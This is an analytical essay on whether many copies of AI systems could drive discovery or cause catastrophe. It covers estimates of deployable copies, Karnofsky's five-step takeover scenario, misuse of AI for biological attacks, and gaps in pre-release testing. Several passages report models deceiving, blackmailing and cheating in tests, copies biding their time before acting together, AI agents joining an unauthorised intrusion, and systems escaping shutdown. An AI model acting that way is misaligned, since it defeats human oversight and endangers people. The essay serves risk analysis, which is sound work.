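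The complaint about understanding would remain even if the agents had plenty of new ideas. If each of the roughly 700 papers took a specialist a month to absorb, all of them would take 58 years of specialist time. A team of people usually learns something from one problem that helps with the next, whereas a model with fixed parameters keeps only what it or its owner writes down. This matters a great deal to mathematicians who want to know why a theorem is true, but not to someone who only needs to know whether it is true.

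Steven Strogatz of Cornell University told The New Indian Express that AI systems could easily solve the questions mathematicians find interesting, if they chose to study them. Antonio Auffinger of Northwestern expects people to keep an important role in deciding which questions to ask.

### Many different minds

Singer and Garzino Demo argue that intellectual progress usually comes from diverse groups rather than leaps by brilliant individuals, and that AI developers should build communities of different models instead of one superintelligent model. Diverse groups explore more possibilities and keep unpopular ideas alive for longer. Some members can take risks while others check the evidence carefully.

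One objection is that a language model trained on late nineteenth-century evidence would have concluded that powered flight was impossible. Singer and Garzino Demo reply that this is a limit of individuals, and that many experts of the time would have agreed with the model. They argue that the Wright brothers succeeded because the wider community allowed a few people to try an unlikely approach while most stayed cautious.

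This argument favours using different reasoners over a thousand copies of one program. Singer and Garzino Demo point out that when a model criticises its own work, it usually has the same gaps in its knowledge that led to the error. They recommend combining models with different training data and designs, but say that copies of one model can provide some of the same benefits if they receive different instructions, such as to reason like an economist or a political theorist. That may be optimistic, since the shared gaps would remain and personalities didn't improve the creativity scores in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. Models from different companies may not be different enough either. In Kohli's test, nine of them were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

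The examples in the historical argument, including the structure of DNA and the COVID-19 vaccines, are all successes, so they don't show how often diverse groups fail. Singer and Garzino Demo also rely on Hong and Page's theorem, whose assumptions already guarantee that a varied team can always make progress.

The agents that Chen and colleagues tested improved without much variety, but they received a score after each attempt and could switch when another approach worked better. Diversity should matter more when early evidence is misleading, as it was with ulcers. If everyone had accepted the 1954 study, nobody would have been looking for the bacteria thirty years later.

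### Ability, diversity or experiment

The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed even though they ran hundreds of experiments, because the ones they chose were weak. Access to experiments may matter more in the natural sciences. Hao and colleagues say that major discoveries have mostly come from new ways of observing nature, and call for AI systems that can collect new data as well as analyse existing data. A thousand copies of an AI system without a laboratory might have suggested looking for the bacteria that cause ulcers, but could not have found them.

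More diversity might not have helped the agents either. Their first ideas were similar to the experts', and a model from another company made many of the same mistakes. But that comparison covered only one other model and one question, and a more varied community might have kept working on a rejected idea.

The agents mainly seem to have lacked judgment about when to abandon an idea and what would count as a worthwhile result. Such judgment is part of individual ability. Opus 4.8 may have done well on the tasks set by Chen and colleagues because a score showed which ideas to keep, so it needed less judgment of its own. However, those tasks also differed from the case studies in other ways, and members of the team behind the two case studies disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, showed poor judgment or became too attached to early conclusions.

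Researchers could test these explanations by giving agents the same open question under three conditions. In one, a hundred copies of a model would work separately and an expert would pick the best paper. Running the model for this could cost up to $300,000. In another, a team of different models would work together. In a third, a single agent would work with an expert who only tells it whether to continue with its current approach. If the single agent did best, a few good decisions would have helped more than a hundred attempts or a more varied team.

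## What this means for catastrophic risk

A thousand copies of an AI system that lacks the judgment to open up a new field of science could still be dangerous, because many dangerous projects need only skills that experts already have. After 1945, for example, several governments built nuclear weapons largely by repeating what others had done. AI might therefore cause a catastrophe, such as millions of deaths or humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, just by supplying very large amounts of ordinary expertise.

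### A population of human-level copies

Many arguments about AI takeover involve a machine far cleverer than people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that this isn't necessary. His essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which he published on his blog Cold Takes, has roughly these steps:

1. Somebody builds a system that can do more or less any intellectual work a person could do remotely from a computer.
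2. Training the system takes far more computing power than running it, so the owner can use the same hardware to run an enormous number of copies.
3. The copies earn money and make their own software more efficient, which allows still more copies to run.
4. The copies work together to take power from people.
5. They gain control of some computers that people can't switch off, and build up their resources from there.

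If all this happened, humanity would face a rival population with similar skills and perhaps similar resources. Karnofsky compares this population to a huge number of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

In this essay he assumes, without arguing for it, that the copies would want to do this, so that he can ask whether they would succeed. He admits that his account of how they might avoid being switched off is speculative. If businesses had put AI systems to work everywhere, the systems could behave well until they saw a chance to act together, as revolutionaries often do. If people had kept AI to a few computers, one escaped copy would have little competition for the remaining computers.

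Size alone doesn't make a population powerful. In the nineteenth century, Britain ruled India, which had many times as many people. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the copies can acquire money, hardware and military equipment before people stop them.

### How many copies could run

Karnofsky estimated the number of copies by dividing the computing needed for training by the computing needed to run one copy for a year:

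copies for one year = C / (r × 31.6 million)

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, r is the number of operations one copy performs each second, and 31.6 million is the number of seconds in a year. Karnofsky set C at 10³⁰ and r at 10¹⁴ for a system built around 2036, using a report by Ajeya Cotra that compared AI systems with the human brain. The result is about 317 million copies, or 6% of the world's working-age population.

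Both inputs are very uncertain. *How large of an army could you make with the first 'human-level' AGIs?* sets r at 10¹⁷, which would reduce Karnofsky's result to about 317,000 copies. Current language models are closer to his value for r. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that GPT-5, a 2025 model, needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token. At 100 tokens a second, GPT-5 would need between 10¹³ and 6 × 10¹³ operations a second.

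His figure for training is much larger than any company has used so far. The largest runs of 2025 used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If a run of that size produced a human-level system, the formula would give only about 160,000 copies.

However, a company can run copies on all its chips, not just those it used for training. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models handled about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens, so the models handled as many tokens as 80 million people would produce. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, counting only work that the models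 could already do.

That calculation assumed OpenAI had the computing power of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives 1.7 million for 2025, about four times the 2024 figure. If OpenAI's computing power quadruples again in 2026 and nothing else changes, the result rises from 7 million workers to about 43 million.

An October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* bases its estimate on the supply of memory instead. It estimates that the AI chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the strongest models, or billions on efficient open ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, and the same share would give them roughly 7 to 51 million agents on the strongest models.

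Some forecasts also include speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at fifty times human speed, using 6% of its computing power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *Counting AGIs*, suggested there would be perhaps 100 million human equivalents once human-level AI exists.

| Estimate | Hardware | Number |
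|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | The computing used to train a human-level system, around 2036 | About 300 million copies for a year |
| *How large of an army could you make* | The computing used for training, in 2050 | About 1 million copies at 100 times human speed |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | 7 million workers |
| AI 2027 | 6% of one company's computing power, end of 2027 | About 1 million copies at 50 times human speed |
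| Epoch AI, 2026 | AI chips shipped worldwide through 2027 | 33 to 171 million agents |

The numbers in the table measure different things, so their rough agreement isn't strong evidence for any of them. AI 2027 also assumes that its million copies are superintelligent.

Falling prices could matter more than the initial number of copies. According to Epoch AI, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a budget that pays for a thousand copies now would pay for 169,000 equally able copies in two years. But in another report, Epoch AI argues that the difficulty of dividing and recombining work might hold back even millions of AI researchers.

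Enough hardware to run tens of millions of agents therefore exists or soon will, but the human-level system in Karnofsky's first step does not exist. Even the strongest models did not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

### Amodei's country of geniuses

In his forecast for biology, Amodei assumed a population of AI copies, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asks what a national security adviser should think if 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman, suddenly appeared somewhere in the world.

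The copies in the country Amodei describes are much smarter than any human expert. He thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and part of that chance comes from plans that people could not have made. A country of 50 million competent professionals would not have that advantage.

Amodei points out that people have had reason to fear countries such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, whose citizens were no smarter than people elsewhere. But those countries had territory, factories and armies. A system running in a datacenter would still depend on electricity and replacement parts from people who may be its opponents.

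### A system's own aims

An AI system might act against people on its own initiative, or a person might use it to do harm. Amodei treats these as separate risks, and they depend on speed, number and ability in different ways.

A system acting for itself needs an unintended goal, and it needs to keep pursuing that goal when people try to stop it. Amodei thinks this could happen, because models have already shown deception, blackmail and cheating in tests. He doesn't accept that training inevitably makes models seek power, because he thinks the case for that is a loose argument about incentives rather than a proof. He expects models to develop many strange behaviours, a few of which could be persistent and destructive.

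The number of systems matters a great deal for catastrophic risk. A human conspirator has to find others who want the same thing, and any of them might talk, whereas copies with the same parameters could share an unwanted goal from the start. But a shared goal doesn't ensure teamwork, since capable models sometimes withhold information from each other. Still, AI agents have already coordinated without permission. In July 2026, hundreds of them took part together in an unauthorised intrusion into another company's computer systems.

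Shared parameters also help the people in charge. If they catch one copy pursuing an unwanted goal, they have good reason to suspect all the others, which isn't true when they catch one dishonest employee.

### An expert team for anyone

A person who wants to cause harm needs much less from AI. The system has to be good enough in the right fields and obey instructions. It doesn't need aims of its own, and the person may not need many copies of it.

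Amodei argues that people have been fairly safe from individual mass murderers because those with the necessary skill rarely have the motive. Someone able to release a plague would probably have a doctorate, a good career and a lot to lose. AI could give the same skill to people who have the motive but lack the training and discipline.

Suppose one person in ten million would carry out such an attack if they could. If 100,000 people have the skill, and skill and motive are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. If AI gives the skill to 100 million people, the expected number rises to ten, even if none of them is smarter than the original 100,000.

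The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that few of these people would try. The work would take months, it could kill the attacker, and many violent people want to choose their victims. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes possible, but that the risk across millions of people over several years is serious.

A different risk comes from small groups that already have power. Amodei notes that dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Millions of obedient copies of an AI system could watch citizens and enforce rules, even if no copy were better at it than a competent official. This may be the clearest case of a catastrophe that requires no exceptional ability, because the danger comes mostly from the copies' number and obedience.

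### Novices in a laboratory

Some harmful projects involve physical work, which doesn't speed up when the planning does. The most direct evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to learn five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was of a kind used in gene therapy.

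Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and lacked the usual filters for dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use.

The models didn't increase the share of people who completed the three main tasks. Of the 77 participants with models, four succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

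With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If the models had doubled the odds of success, it would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. In a combined analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further on average, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

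According to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested that models might double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. The trial's range includes a doubling but not a tripling, although the comparison is rough because Anthropic and the trial measured different tasks.

The participants struggled partly because, as novices, they couldn't tell good advice from bad, and the materials the models suggested for one of the tasks were often wrong. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, presumably because some manual skills are easier to show than to describe.

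The models are now more than a year old, and later ones may make fewer mistakes. The participants also worked alone, could use the models poorly, and had only four hours of training in using them. But the trial was easier than reality in some ways, because the laboratory was fully equipped and the participants didn't have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one project.

More copies would have helped only with part of this. A thousand experts on the telephone could check each other's advice, but they couldn't steady a novice's hands or make cells grow faster. By Amdahl's law, the time spent waiting for cells to grow limits the gain from faster thought. The same limit applies to an AI system acting for itself. Karnofsky expects it to recruit people or operate robots, but hired people would work at human speed.

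### Defenders with copies of their own

Speed and numbers help an attacker most in cyberattacks, where almost all the work can be done on a computer. Amodei worries less about cyberattacks than about biological attacks, partly because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill as many people and partly because defenders have a better chance of keeping up with them.

An attacker has an advantage because it may need only one usable flaw, while a defender must find them all. If a program has 100 flaws and the defender's agents have a 95% chance of finding each one, their chance of finding all of them is only 0.6%. But an attacker running the same model would probably tend to miss the same flaws. Such correlated errors weaken a vote among copies, but they help a defender who searches first. The defender loses this benefit if the attacker has a different model or if users are slow to install the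 repairs.

Biological attacks are harder to defend against because a disease spreads by itself, while vaccines and treatments need many people to organise quickly. A thousand copies of a model might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but factories would still have to make it. Amodei therefore puts more weight on prevention, including filters that block dangerous answers. These filters make up close to 5% of running costs on some Anthropic models, which gives a less careful company a reason to leave them out. He also supports compulsory checks on synthetic DNA orders, which US federal law does not require.

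Karnofsky doubts that competing AI systems would keep each other in check, because systems belonging to different owners might side with one another against people. If they did, defenders would have no copies they could trust. But this is a much stronger assumption than one company's system going wrong. If the other systems didn't side with it, a rogue system with 1% of the world's chips would face opponents with up to 99 times as many.

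### Institutions and deployment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think arguments like Karnofsky's pay too little attention to how people adopt technology. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. Factory owners took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their factories and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

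They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. A hospital or an army can decide what a system may control. They expect organisations to demand reliable performance on minor tasks before trusting a system with major ones, which would give people time to find faults.

Cautious deployment is a good answer to the scenario in which AI systems already run much of the economy before they turn against people. Hundreds of millions of copies can't misuse weapons or power stations that nobody has connected them to. But not every organisation is cautious. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler after an update, and the company soon put it back into service. AI companies also adopt their own systems quickly, as Anthropic has done in its research.

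Slow adoption offers less protection against people who want to do harm, because they don't need a hospital's approval or a redesigned factory. Narayanan and Kapoor propose strengthening defences outside the model, such as email filters that catch fraudulent messages whoever wrote them. This works better against fraud than against a contagious disease, where one failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

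### What a short test of one copy can miss

Before releasing a model, companies test whether it can do dangerous things. If one copy fails at a dangerous task when given a few hours, that may be only weak evidence about what many copies could do in a month.

Suppose a project has five steps and a copy has a 10% chance of completing each one. Its chance of completing all five in a single try is one in 100,000, so a tester who ran the whole project a hundred times would almost certainly see it fail every time. But as with the twenty lemmas, many copies could attempt each step separately if a reliable check shows when that step is done. With 44 attempts at each step, they would have a 95% chance of completing the project.

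A short test can also stop too early, since some of Astra's solutions to Erdős conjectures needed more than the original budget. Testing one copy can't show how well copies cooperate, or what they could do once somebody finds a better way to organise them, as Anthropic did for its Fermat agents.

Unwanted behaviour raises a similar problem, even without teamwork. If a model does something harmful once in 100,000 tasks, a test of a thousand tasks has a 99% chance of missing it. Deployed on ten million tasks a day, the model would do it about a hundred times daily. Amodei adds that models can behave differently in different circumstances, so a problem might not appear in small-scale tests at all.

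Tests can also overstate what models can do. Models had beaten experts on written biology questions before Hong and colleagues found that they gave little benefit in the laboratory. In RE-Bench, agents lost their early lead over people.

Testers can learn more by scoring each step separately, as Hong and colleagues did, because a hundred attempts are enough to detect a 10% success rate on a step. They can also raise the number of copies and the time limit in stages to see whether results are still improving when the money runs out. If so, the last score is a lower bound on what a user with more money could get from the same model.
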